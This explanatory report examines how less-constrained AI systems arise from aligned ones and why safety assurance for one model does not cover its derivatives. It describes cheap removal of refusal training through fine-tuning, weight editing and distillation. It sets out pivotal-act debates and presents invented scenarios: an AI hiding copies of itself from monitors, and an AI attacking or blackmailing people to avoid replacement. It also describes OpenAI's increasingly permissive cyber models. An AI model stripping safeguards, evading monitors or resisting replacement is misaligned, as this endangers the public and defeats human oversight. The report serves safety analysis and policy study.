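# Less-constrained AI systems after an aligned one is built, and why assurance for one model does not cover its derivatives

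## Aligned models, safeguards and derivatives

A less-constrained AI system carries out requests that a more careful system of similar skill would refuse or block. A constraint is anything that limits what a model will do or who may use it, whether it is built into the model or added around it. Many less-constrained systems are made from a careful one. A developer trains a large language model, teaches it to decline certain requests, and adds filters and monitoring. Later the same developer, a customer or a stranger produces a version with fewer of these constraints. A derivative is a model that someone makes from another, for instance by training it further or editing its weights.

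An aligned model is one that reliably acts as its developer intends, which includes declining what the developer wants it to decline. Some researchers define alignment more fully, in terms of goals and values, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what the field should work on, points out that scientists cannot yet tell what coherent goals or values present systems have, if any. Most research therefore uses the narrower definition of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Alignment in this sense is an observation about how a particular network behaves in a particular setting, so it does not cover a modified network or a different setting.

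### How developers build a model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are called weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast body of text. In pre-training, they run the network through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text competently, but which developers have not yet trained to act as an assistant or refuse requests.

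Post-training supplies both. Developers show the base model worked examples, reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. This takes far less computation than pre-training but a good deal of human labour.

The model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025, went through the same sequence. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first filtered harmful material out of the training text, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. The training run then took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about three months on a thousand chips. In post-training the model learned to reason step by step, to use tools such as a web browser, and to refuse a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice. The resulting file is roughly 65 gigabytes and holds 117 billion numbers, called weights. The model's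 learned tendency to refuse is stored in weights, as its knowledge of chemistry and French is, and not in a separate component, so anyone who can change the weights can change what the model refuses.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

People rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Protections added outside the model are system-level safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account closures. OpenAI's *path to astra*, which covers the preparations for releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026, describes the company's defences against abuse as layers. The model's refusals come from post-training and are the only layer contained in its weights. Outside the model, classifiers look for signs of dangerous use, and staff and software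 search for abuse that has already happened and disrupt it.

That matters little while the developer keeps the weights private. A closed-weight model runs under its developer's control, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on control over access, so no developer can impose them on everyone once the weights are public. Refusal training stays in the downloaded model, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. When AISI ran hacking tests on two leading open-weight models in 2026, the models' safeguards barely interfered.

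Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that releasing a filter with a model's weights is well worth doing, although anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off. OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people would be building systems with gpt-oss. It warned that some of them would need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's service.

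A developer also cannot recall an open model after releasing it. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from one website. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies already on private machines.

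Filtering hazardous text out of the pre-training data also gives a model protection that stays with its weights, and this seems to last better than refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that models filtered this way resist harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards, because nobody can reactivate a skill the model never learned. The framework therefore slightly overstates its case when it calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. Filtering is not complete protection, since a user can give the model the missing documents at the time of use.

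### Capability, disposition and permission

What a model can do, what it tends to do and what the surrounding system lets it do are separate matters, though the phrase "a safe model" blurs them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, lists them separately. Its capabilities include hacking and long-range planning, its propensities include a tendency to deceive, and its "affordances" and other circumstances include access to tools, the degree of human oversight and how the developer releases the model.

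Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In the standard theory of testing, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when the tendency is neither too weak nor too strong.

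Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance has the highest average payoff ($15), but a model that can calculate this can still choose wrongly by being too timid or too reckless. The team also tested six families of language models, deliberately pushing their tendencies one way or the other. Capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either alone. The four tendencies measured were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, so the experiment supports the general distinction between capability and propensity but does not measure any dangerous disposition.

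A developer can change what users may do with a model without changing the model's abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported at the model's release that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. But the public could use it only for defensive work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses. OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits and planned to let vetted users do more complex work later, under an arrangement called trusted access.

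An aligned model can become less constrained without gaining new capabilities. Someone may change its disposition, for example by training away its refusals, or may leave its weights unchanged and loosen the restrictions in the system around it. Capability tests before and after either change might show no difference.

### Misuse and misaligned action

Looser constraints affect two dangers, misuse and misaligned action, which call for different remedies. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim and the model helps. An entirely obedient model can cause harm this way. In misaligned action, the model does something that the people running it did not intend and would have stopped. The European Commission lists "loss of control", in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as a separate risk from cyberattacks, weapons and large-scale manipulation.

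Loosening a model's constraints can raise both the risk that people misuse it and the risk that it acts in ways nobody intended. Monitoring that would catch a user planning a break-in may also catch an AI agent exceeding its instructions, so an operator who runs the model without monitoring could miss either one. Retraining a model to refuse less may also change its other tendencies unintentionally.

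The evidence for the two dangers is uneven, however. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because no substantial evidence shows that it does. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the evidence is thin because, as they point out, developers cannot see what happens to a model after people download it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a possibility between the two dangers, in which people lose control of a highly autonomous system because somebody deliberately released it.

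### Routes to a less-constrained system

Who can produce a less-constrained system depends on the route. Tse and colleagues sort these people into four groups. Ordinary users run models they find, without changing the weights. Skilled developers have a single powerful computer and public tools for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). Professional teams can retrain and re-engineer a whole model. Well-resourced actors have the money, data and expertise of a developer. The table uses these groups, and its cost comparisons are rough orders of magnitude.

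| Route | Who can do it | Cost beside training the original | What the new system inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed safeguards: loosening filters, monitoring or access rules | The developer, for a closed model; anyone running it, for an open one | Almost nothing; no training takes place | The same weights, skills and refusals; only the outer protection changes |
| Fine-tuning | Skilled developers with the weights; customers, where a developer sells fine-tuning | A tiny fraction | Nearly all the skills; refusals may weaken or vanish |
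| Editing of weights: changing chosen weights directly | Skilled developers with the weights | A tiny fraction | Nearly all the skills, apart from the behaviour under edit |
| Merging: combining the weights of several models | Skilled developers with compatible models | A tiny fraction | A mixture of the parents' skills and dispositions |
| Compression: removing weights, or storing them less precisely | Skilled developers with the weights | A small fraction | Most of the skills; refusals may not survive intact |
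| Distillation: training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" | Anyone with a student model and enough of the teacher's answers, even if the teacher is closed | A small fraction, given an existing student | Skills on show in the answers; refusals only if the examples or the student already contain them |
| Retraining from the same base | The developer; professional teams, where the base model is public | Well below the original, as pre-training is already done | The base model's knowledge and gaps, without the later refusals |
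| Independent construction | Well-resourced actors | Comparable | No weights; at most published methods |

Removing a model's safety training can cost far less than building a leading system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building one from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Lermen and colleagues, in an earlier study cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Llama 2 is an old model that never cost hundreds of millions to build, so the two figures do not give an exact ratio, but any plausible correction would still leave a large gap. Some researchers have also used distillation to produce a highly capable student model from as few as 1,000 examples from a strong teacher.

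People usually compress a model for an innocent reason, to run it on cheaper machines. OpenAI itself stored most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b at about four bits each, which lets the model fit on a single data-centre chip. Fine-tuning, too, is mostly used to adapt a model to a language or a trade, but it can weaken the model's refusals even when nobody wants it to.

Size still protects the largest open models to some extent. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning them takes serious computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But a professional team needs to strip a model's safeguards only once. If it publishes the result, ordinary users can run the altered copy without knowing how it was made. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

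Keeping a model's weights closed does not fully protect its safeguards, because most commercial developers sell fine-tuning access, and researchers have used it to weaken refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites this against proposals to restrict open models, arguing that a ban on open weights would not fix the underlying weakness. That conclusion goes too far, because a developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect what customers do and withdraw the fine-tuned model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that closed models share the problem, but that it is far easier to exploit and impossible to undo when the weights are public.

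Independent construction is the only route that no safeguard on the original model can affect. The only obstacles are money, skill and time, and the time can be short. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, matched the hacking skills of the best closed models of four to seven months earlier.

### What assurance covers

Assurance is a reasoned claim, supported by evidence, that a specified model is safe enough in a specified use and against named dangers. The idea comes from older industries such as nuclear power, where Britain formally introduced the "safety case" in 1965. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), asks for a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for one reactor does not cover another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction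 for AI Systems* (2026) adds that an AI system's risks change with fine-tuning and context, so the system being assessed may itself change.

OpenAI's finding on gpt-oss-120b shows how specific an assurance claim has to be. The company tested the model as released and found it below its "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in AI self-improvement. To simulate an attacker, its staff then fine-tuned private versions to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and chemistry and in hacking. An internal review group concluded that these versions also stayed below "High". This assurance is better than most because it covers some derivatives as well as the original, but it covers the derivatives in only two of the three fields and only against the training methods that OpenAI had in August 2025.

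Tse and colleagues propose that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training, architecture, available tools or the way it is made available to the public. Evidence about the old version may still make it more likely that the new one is safe, but the original claim was about the old version. For an open-weight model, the developer who ran the tests doesn't know most of the people making such changes.

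## The argument that one aligned system is not enough

People who alter a released model and rivals who build their own also figure in an older argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. The argument starts from the generous assumption that somebody has already aligned an AGI.

1. A developer builds a powerful AI system and aligns it.
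2. The knowledge, weights or hardware needed to build or run similar systems spreads to other people.
3. Some of those people want fewer constraints, or take less care.
4. One dangerous system can do harm that the aligned systems can neither prevent nor undo.
5. So aligning the first system does not settle whether people are safe.

An aligned system serves its developer's aims, which may be to write software or cure diseases. Other people's projects carry on as before unless the developer also wants the system to stop them and it has the power to do so. Someone can accept every step of this argument and still expect a good outcome, because the premises do not specify how likely the dangerous system is.

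Evidence from today's models shows that capability spreads and that people want fewer constraints. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and many altered copies are available online. There is no such evidence for the claim about irreversible harm, which rests on reasoning about systems more powerful than today's. Most of the serious disagreement is about that claim.

### How the argument developed

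Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, stated the argument starkly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). In it, Yudkowsky describes a developer that uses safe AI for something mild, such as improving public debate. He does not object to this, but says it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so a year later. The passage includes no calculation for either figure. Yudkowsky adds a deadline to the basic premises. If rivals are only months behind, a developer cannot make the world safe by building a weak, harmless system, however well it behaves.

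Critch had heard much the same reasoning from dozens of people, and broke it into steps in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). The first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. He changes "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second premise, because he does not think that stopping the other projects is one company's job. He therefore agrees that one aligned system is not enough, but disagrees sharply about the remedy.

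The argument applies even if alignment turns out to be easy and reliable and every developer uses it. Each system would then obey its owner, and the danger would come from the owners. The more people own systems that can improve themselves, the more likely it is that one owner will order a system to hide, grow stronger and seize power, if only for fear that somebody else will do it first. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. There may be only one round, so nobody could punish the attacker afterwards.

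A developer could train its system to refuse any such order, but people with the weights could train that refusal away. The nearest precedent for a stable standoff is nuclear weapons. Nine states have them and have so far avoided a nuclear war with each other. This is only partly reassuring, because model weights, unlike warheads, can be downloaded.

### Why constraints might loosen by small steps

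Constraints can erode even if no one sets out to build a dangerous system. Customers will pay for fewer refusals. A security analyst whose AI model won't examine a virus has good reason to switch to one that will. Monitoring and long safety tests cost money and delay a release, so a rival that cuts back on them can charge less or launch sooner. If developers then compare each new version only with the previous one, every change looks small.

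Small changes compound across releases, and a developer that compares each release only with the previous one would miss the total. Suppose, as an invented example, that each release refuses 5% fewer borderline requests than the one before. After ten releases the model would refuse 0.95^10, or about 60%, of what the original refused, and after twenty about 36%, though no single release would have looked alarming. The drift need not all be in one direction, since a developer may tighten its rules after an incident. Some loosening is also an improvement, because models refuse many harmless requests.

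In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, strongly rejects the common view that every AI developer would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, and many developers race because they want to, a promise that their rivals will hold back would not be enough to stop them. He thinks humanity is taking far more risk than it should, but that things have roughly a 50% chance of going well even if it goes on being reckless.

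Competition may also preserve some safety work because it improves the product. A model that misreads its instructions, deletes the wrong files or lies about having finished a job is less useful to customers. People who want a model that never refuses still want it to do what they ask, so they too have reason to keep the training that makes it reliable.

Users' self-interest only protects the part of alignment that benefits them. A model that refuses to help with an attack protects strangers but denies the user what they asked for. A commercial developer may still keep the refusal for fear of lawsuits and scandal. An anonymous person altering a downloaded model has much less to fear from either.

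Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, doubts that the market will force developers to solve alignment in time. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, he writes that people can probably build valuable AI products without solving it. Engineers usually fix a problem because its failures are too obvious to ignore, but obvious alignment failures might come too late.

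### Whether later systems will resemble the first

Later builders may copy the first aligned system. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so most organisations that want one will rent or license a system that already exists. A government or company that insists on building its own will probably follow a recipe that has worked before, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first system to help build the next. By the time small, reckless groups can afford to build an equivalent system, the leaders may be so far ahead that those groups pose little threat.

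If all this holds, most advanced systems will be about equally well aligned, which some researchers call homogeneity. Nobody would then need to worry about a contest between aligned and misaligned systems, because the two would rarely exist at the same time. But the alignment of the first system would matter even more, because other systems would share its flaws as well as its strengths.

The weak point is the inference that similarly built systems will behave similarly. Two systems can share an algorithm, or even a base model, and still behave differently because their owners fine-tuned them on different data for different work. An owner can also make a system behave differently on purpose and at little cost, as the removal of Llama 2's safety training showed.

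Even a faithfully copied alignment method may work only up to some level of capability. A rival who adopts the method and then trains a system beyond that level would be relying on a guarantee that no longer applies. And until somebody finds a method that works, developers are likely to try many different ones. Copying therefore addresses honest carelessness well but does little about people who deliberately remove constraints.

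### Fifty projects

When many projects are building AI, a dangerous, unconstrained system can be likely even if each project is unlikely to produce one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 projects each have a 2% chance per year of doing so. If the projects are independent, meaning that one project's failure makes another's no more or less likely, the chance that none of them produces such a system in a given year is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 64%.

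If an event has a yearly chance p in each of n independent projects, the chance that it happens in at least one of them in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one dangerous system in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 independent projects, 2% each | 64% |
| 5 independent projects, 2% each | 10% |
| 200 independent projects, 2% each | 98% |
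| 50 independent projects, 0.2% each | 10% |
| 50 projects, 2% each, which all fail together or not at all | 2% |
| 50 projects sharing one method, with a 10% chance that the method is flawed and, if so, a 20% chance of failure for each project | 10% |
| 49 careful projects at 0.1% each, and one reckless project at 50% | 52% |

The 64% figure assumes that projects fail independently. If they share a method, each project still has a 2% chance of failure (10% of 20%), but the chance that at least one fails drops to 10%. Real projects use the same published research and similar chips, and they hire from one another, so 64% is too high to the extent that these links make their failures correlated.

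But homogeneity has a drawback. When projects share a method, dangerous systems appear in fewer years, but more of them appear at once. If fifty projects each have a 2% chance per year of producing a dangerous system, they produce one a year on average, whether or not their failures are linked. If they share a method, nine years in ten bring no dangerous systems and the tenth brings about ten. Defenders who could cope with one might be unable to cope with ten at once.

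In the example with one reckless project, the 49 careful projects alone would give a yearly chance of about 5%, and the reckless one raises it to 52%. Making the careful projects even more careful would hardly lower that chance.

None of these percentages was measured, and nobody knows the true figure for any real project. The formula also counts dangerous systems rather than catastrophes, and defenders may stop some of those systems before they do lasting harm.

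### Whether aligned systems can defend against dangerous ones

Christiano expects aligned systems to be a large part of the defence. He thinks progress will be gradual. Long before any AI could overpower humanity with exotic technology such as molecular machines, slightly weaker systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have radically advanced human research. AI would therefore already have changed the world by the time a late hostile system arrived.

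Aligned systems could speed up alignment research and convince sceptics that the danger is real. They could also use up what Christiano calls the "free energy" that might otherwise let a hostile system grow explosively. This roughly means readily available resources, such as poorly guarded computers and easy ways to make money. No single contribution has to be decisive.

A head start might strengthen the defenders. Whoever has aligned AI first can use it to expand research, industry and security, so that a later rival with equally good technology still has far fewer machines and factories. But the aligned system answers to humans, so this advantage depends on people letting it expand. Voters or officials may well be frightened by an AI-run industrial base that grows that fast, even if the AI's makers assure them that it is aligned.

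One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* put a similar case to Critch, asking why other projects would be fatal if the leading one could supply vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals make deals. But the reader then noted that safety takes time and money, so a less careful project might overtake the safe one, whose defences depend on its lead.

Attackers also have advantages. They need to find only one weak point, so defenders must protect all of them. In a comment on *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series by the researcher Steven Byrnes, Max Ra quotes a passage about further asymmetries: AGIs outside human control can steal resources, spread lies, and cause wars or pandemics, and they don't have to get many humans with different views to agree before they act.

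*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* is the fullest treatment of the question and considers two kinds of attack. In the slower kind, an AI system becomes part of the economy and perhaps the armed forces, hides its aims, gathers resources and strikes when it is ready. Defenders have time to respond, but they have to detect the deception. In the faster kind, a less capable system attacks early, perhaps straight from the laboratory, because it expects its developers to replace it soon. It might disrupt power and finance, or blackmail people into helping it. Defenders have almost no time to respond, though the attacker is weaker and may be taking an unwise risk.

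The law limits what defenders can do with an aligned AI, because the people who own it must obey the law. A private company's defensive AI could protect its clients' machines but do little elsewhere. An AI working for the police could act only within its own country and after somebody had broken a law, so it could not stop a takeover achieved through legal persuasion. An army's AI could act abroad but might start a war. If the dangerous system's owner wants it to take over, or denies that it is a threat, defenders cannot count on the owner's permission to shut it down. However, defenders have lawful access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, which a system operating illegally would have to steal or fake.

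*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* recommends many overlapping defences, so that one layer catches what another misses. In its invented example, a logistics system named LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests and then starts hiding copies of itself in neighbouring networks. Outside security monitors detect unusual traffic, a separate monitoring service detects unusual use of computing power, and human operators cut the system off. They succeed because independent observers were watching and the system moved slowly. An altered copy run on private machines would have no such observers until it began to affect other people's networks.

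Layered defence fails if offence beats defence in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover, which the same analysis calls the "single domain theorem". The theorem is true almost by definition, and it does not show that such a domain exists. Biology is the most worrying candidate. The analysis rates it "strongly offense dominant" at present and suggests that an extremely deadly engineered disease might be enough for takeover. It concludes that the overall balance is uncertain, which seems right because its ratings of each domain are, by its own account, speculative.

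Good defences would still reduce the risk a great deal. If defenders stopped 95% of the dangerous systems in the example of 50 independent projects, each project's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would fall from 2% to 0.1%, and the combined yearly chance would fall from 64% to about 5%. If nothing else improved, however, the risk over twenty years would be about 63%, nearly the same as the risk in one year without the defences. Defenders would therefore have to use those two decades to improve.

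Much therefore depends on what defenders can do with their lead. A few months may be enough to find and patch flaws in important software, but it is too short to build vaccine factories or replace a power grid's control systems, so people may remain exposed even after that software is secured.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky does not expect ordinary defences to hold, and looks instead for a "pivotal act". This is a single, very large action in which the first developer uses aligned AI to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He uses it to convey how drastic the act would have to be, not as a worked-out plan.

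He argues, in the passage Critch quotes, that nothing gentler will do because it takes a great deal of power to prevent every other project on Earth from succeeding. A system that powerful can't rely on weakness to keep it safe, so its developer has to align it well enough that it uses its power only for the intended task. Critch agrees with this part of the argument and thinks it is a good reason for no single group to attempt a pivotal act.

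*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that a company planning to shut down all its rivals by force would run into problems well before it acted. The plan might involve hacking rivals' computers, wrecking their hardware with tiny robots, turning the public against them with automated media campaigns, or making threats. The company would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would not trust it, and as it grew, its own people would come to distrust each other. Once it had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

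The plan would also leak, if only because staff change jobs. Rival companies would then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and would race harder to build AGI first, although the plan was meant to end the race. If the company went ahead, it would be relying on its AGI to intervene in other people's property on a vast scale, even though the AGI might be misaligned in ways nobody had understood.

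Critch also argues that even if unsafe projects are likely to follow the first safe one, the first developer doesn't have to stop them alone. It will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation. He still thinks humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

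Christiano also objects that a company with enough hard power to impose limits on computer chips could impose anything else it liked, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond and how hard it would be to take over the world in secret. Christiano thinks success through ordinary policy work would be historically unusual, but he puts its odds well above Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival.

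Fearing a race among many AGI owners is in tension with fearing that any pivotal act would fail. If striking first would give one owner lasting control, a careful owner could strike first and prevent all later attacks, which would be a pivotal act. If no strike can give lasting control, owners have less incentive to strike first. The two fears are consistent only if a decisive strike is possible but so bloody or frightening that careful people delay it, and someone less scrupulous strikes before they do.

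### Limiting who can build

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching the same goal in stages and through many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One state might design the devices and others might install them, each under its own laws. Because the world would change gradually, people could correct mistakes along the way, and no laboratory would have to recruit staff willing to attack its neighbours. Critch argues that this approach is safer and more practical than a single act by a single institution, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

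Yudkowsky replies in the comments that the plan sounds mild because it is vague. He asks who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to submit. He says he chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any such scheme would be. Another commenter asks what the network would do if a suspect computer were in China or Russia, and how often it would fire at the wrong one. These are fair questions. Dividing the work among many institutions makes it harder for any one of them to abuse the system, but it does not reduce the surveillance the system needs.

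A reader of Critch's earlier essay raises the opposite problem, that nobody may act at all. People who favour a pivotal act usually imagine a world in which most institutions are not worried about AI, and telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does little good if they cannot persuade it to care. Christiano shares some of this pessimism. He says that keeping everyone from building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would meet such a challenge, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

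Aligned AI would not remove the need for that coordination. A government with the political support to stop a dangerous project before release can already do so. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that without that support, an aligned defensive AI would have no legal right to stop the project either. Aligned systems could make the rules easier to enforce, for example by helping to check that countries keep to a treaty. But the rules would have to be much the same whether or not an aligned AGI existed, because they must stop other people from building or running a dangerous one.

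Restrictions on building less-constrained systems would also have to last, which troubles many people who accept the case for them. If hardware gets cheaper and methods improve, a regulator would have to watch smaller and smaller projects, and eventually perhaps personal computers. A government with that much access to its citizens' machines could use it against political opponents.

In the invented example, cutting the number of independent projects from 50 to 5 lowers the yearly chance that at least one builds a dangerous system from 64% to 10%. But if each project's yearly risk stays at 2%, five projects running for ten years carry the same total risk as fifty running for one. Limits on who can build AI systems do more lasting good if the remaining projects use the time to become safer.

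## OpenAI's cyber models, each more permissive than the last

In 2026, leading developers deliberately made less-constrained versions of their own models for vetted customers, most of whom defend computer systems professionally. The arguments in this report usually assume that a rival or a stranger runs the dangerous project. In April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could also examine finished programs for malicious code. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* presents it as an answer to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had announced the week before.

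By November, three more cyber models had followed. OpenAI made both the ordinary and the permissive versions and tested some of them side by side, so its figures show unusually clearly how much a model's willingness can change while its skills change much less.

### Three levels of access to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5 that the company offered in May 2026. The public got the model with standard safeguards. Security workers vetted by OpenAI could join Trusted Access for Cyber and use GPT-5.5 with looser filters. A smaller group, responsible for securing critical infrastructure, could try a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to behave differently.

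Trusted access mainly changes the classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests. Vetted users run into fewer blocks when they look for vulnerabilities, analyze malware or check that a patch works. The safeguards still block requests to steal credentials, deploy malware, attack third parties' systems or stay hidden after a break-in.

OpenAI demonstrated the levels with a flaw in widely used web software that the software's makers had disclosed five months earlier. When a user asked for code that exploits the flaw, default GPT-5.5 declined and offered tools for detecting vulnerable versions instead. Under trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asked for a test against a live website, GPT-5.5 declined even under trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and confirmed that it worked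 on a local test server.

The second request named a website but included no proof that the user had permission to attack it. Security firms routinely attack clients' sites to test them, but the same attack would be a crime for most other people. A model cannot distinguish these cases from the wording of the request, so OpenAI has to do so earlier, when it decides who gets access.

OpenAI described the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. So the preview differed from the original mainly in refusing less, and its skills were much the same. By the full release in June, its skills had improved too. SQ Magazine reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of security skills, and outperformed standard GPT-5.5.

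### GPT-5.6-Cyber and the two Daybreak tiers

On 10 August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, built from its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol. It also divided defenders' access into two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue provides Sol without the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red provides the specialised cyber models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), most security teams should start with Blue, while Red is for teams whose authorised work includes developing exploits or simulating attacks.

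Sol declines some risky requests even without an outside filter, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to decline fewer. To measure the difference, the company gave each system requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and counted how often it complied.

| System | Difference from the public GPT-5.6 Sol | Advanced security requests completed |
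|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | None | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | No outer filters on security requests | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | An earlier model, trained to be more permissive | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Further training, for fewer refusals and more skill | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point, so the refusals trained into Sol's weights account for almost all the blocking of these requests. The filters probably matter more for milder requests, since OpenAI acknowledges that they also block legitimate defensive work. They are also meant to catch users who trick the model into complying, which this test does not measure.

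Retraining had a far larger effect. GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused about 43% of the requests, and security researchers complained about it. GPT-5.6-Cyber refused 5%. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a tool to get past the prompts that guard saved secrets on a Mac. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the company's most permissive model in May, refused, but by August GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. OpenAI chose to reduce these refusals, measured the result and published it, though commercial pressure can also erode refusals without anyone noticing.

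### Willingness and skill

The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interprets the jump to 95.0% as a gain in compliance, not raw intelligence. That reading is right because the completion rate measures whether a model responds, not whether its code works. The rate also doesn't distinguish sensible refusals from needless ones, so a model that granted every request, including plainly criminal ones, would score 100%.

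The chance that a model delivers a working result from a single request is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose, as an invented example, that Sol would succeed at 60% of the tasks it attempted and GPT-5.6-Cyber at 50%. Through Daybreak Blue, Sol would deliver a working result for 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2%, of requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber would deliver one for 0.95 × 0.50, or 47.5%. The less skilled model would produce working results about forty times as often for this kind of work, whether the user was a defender or an attacker.

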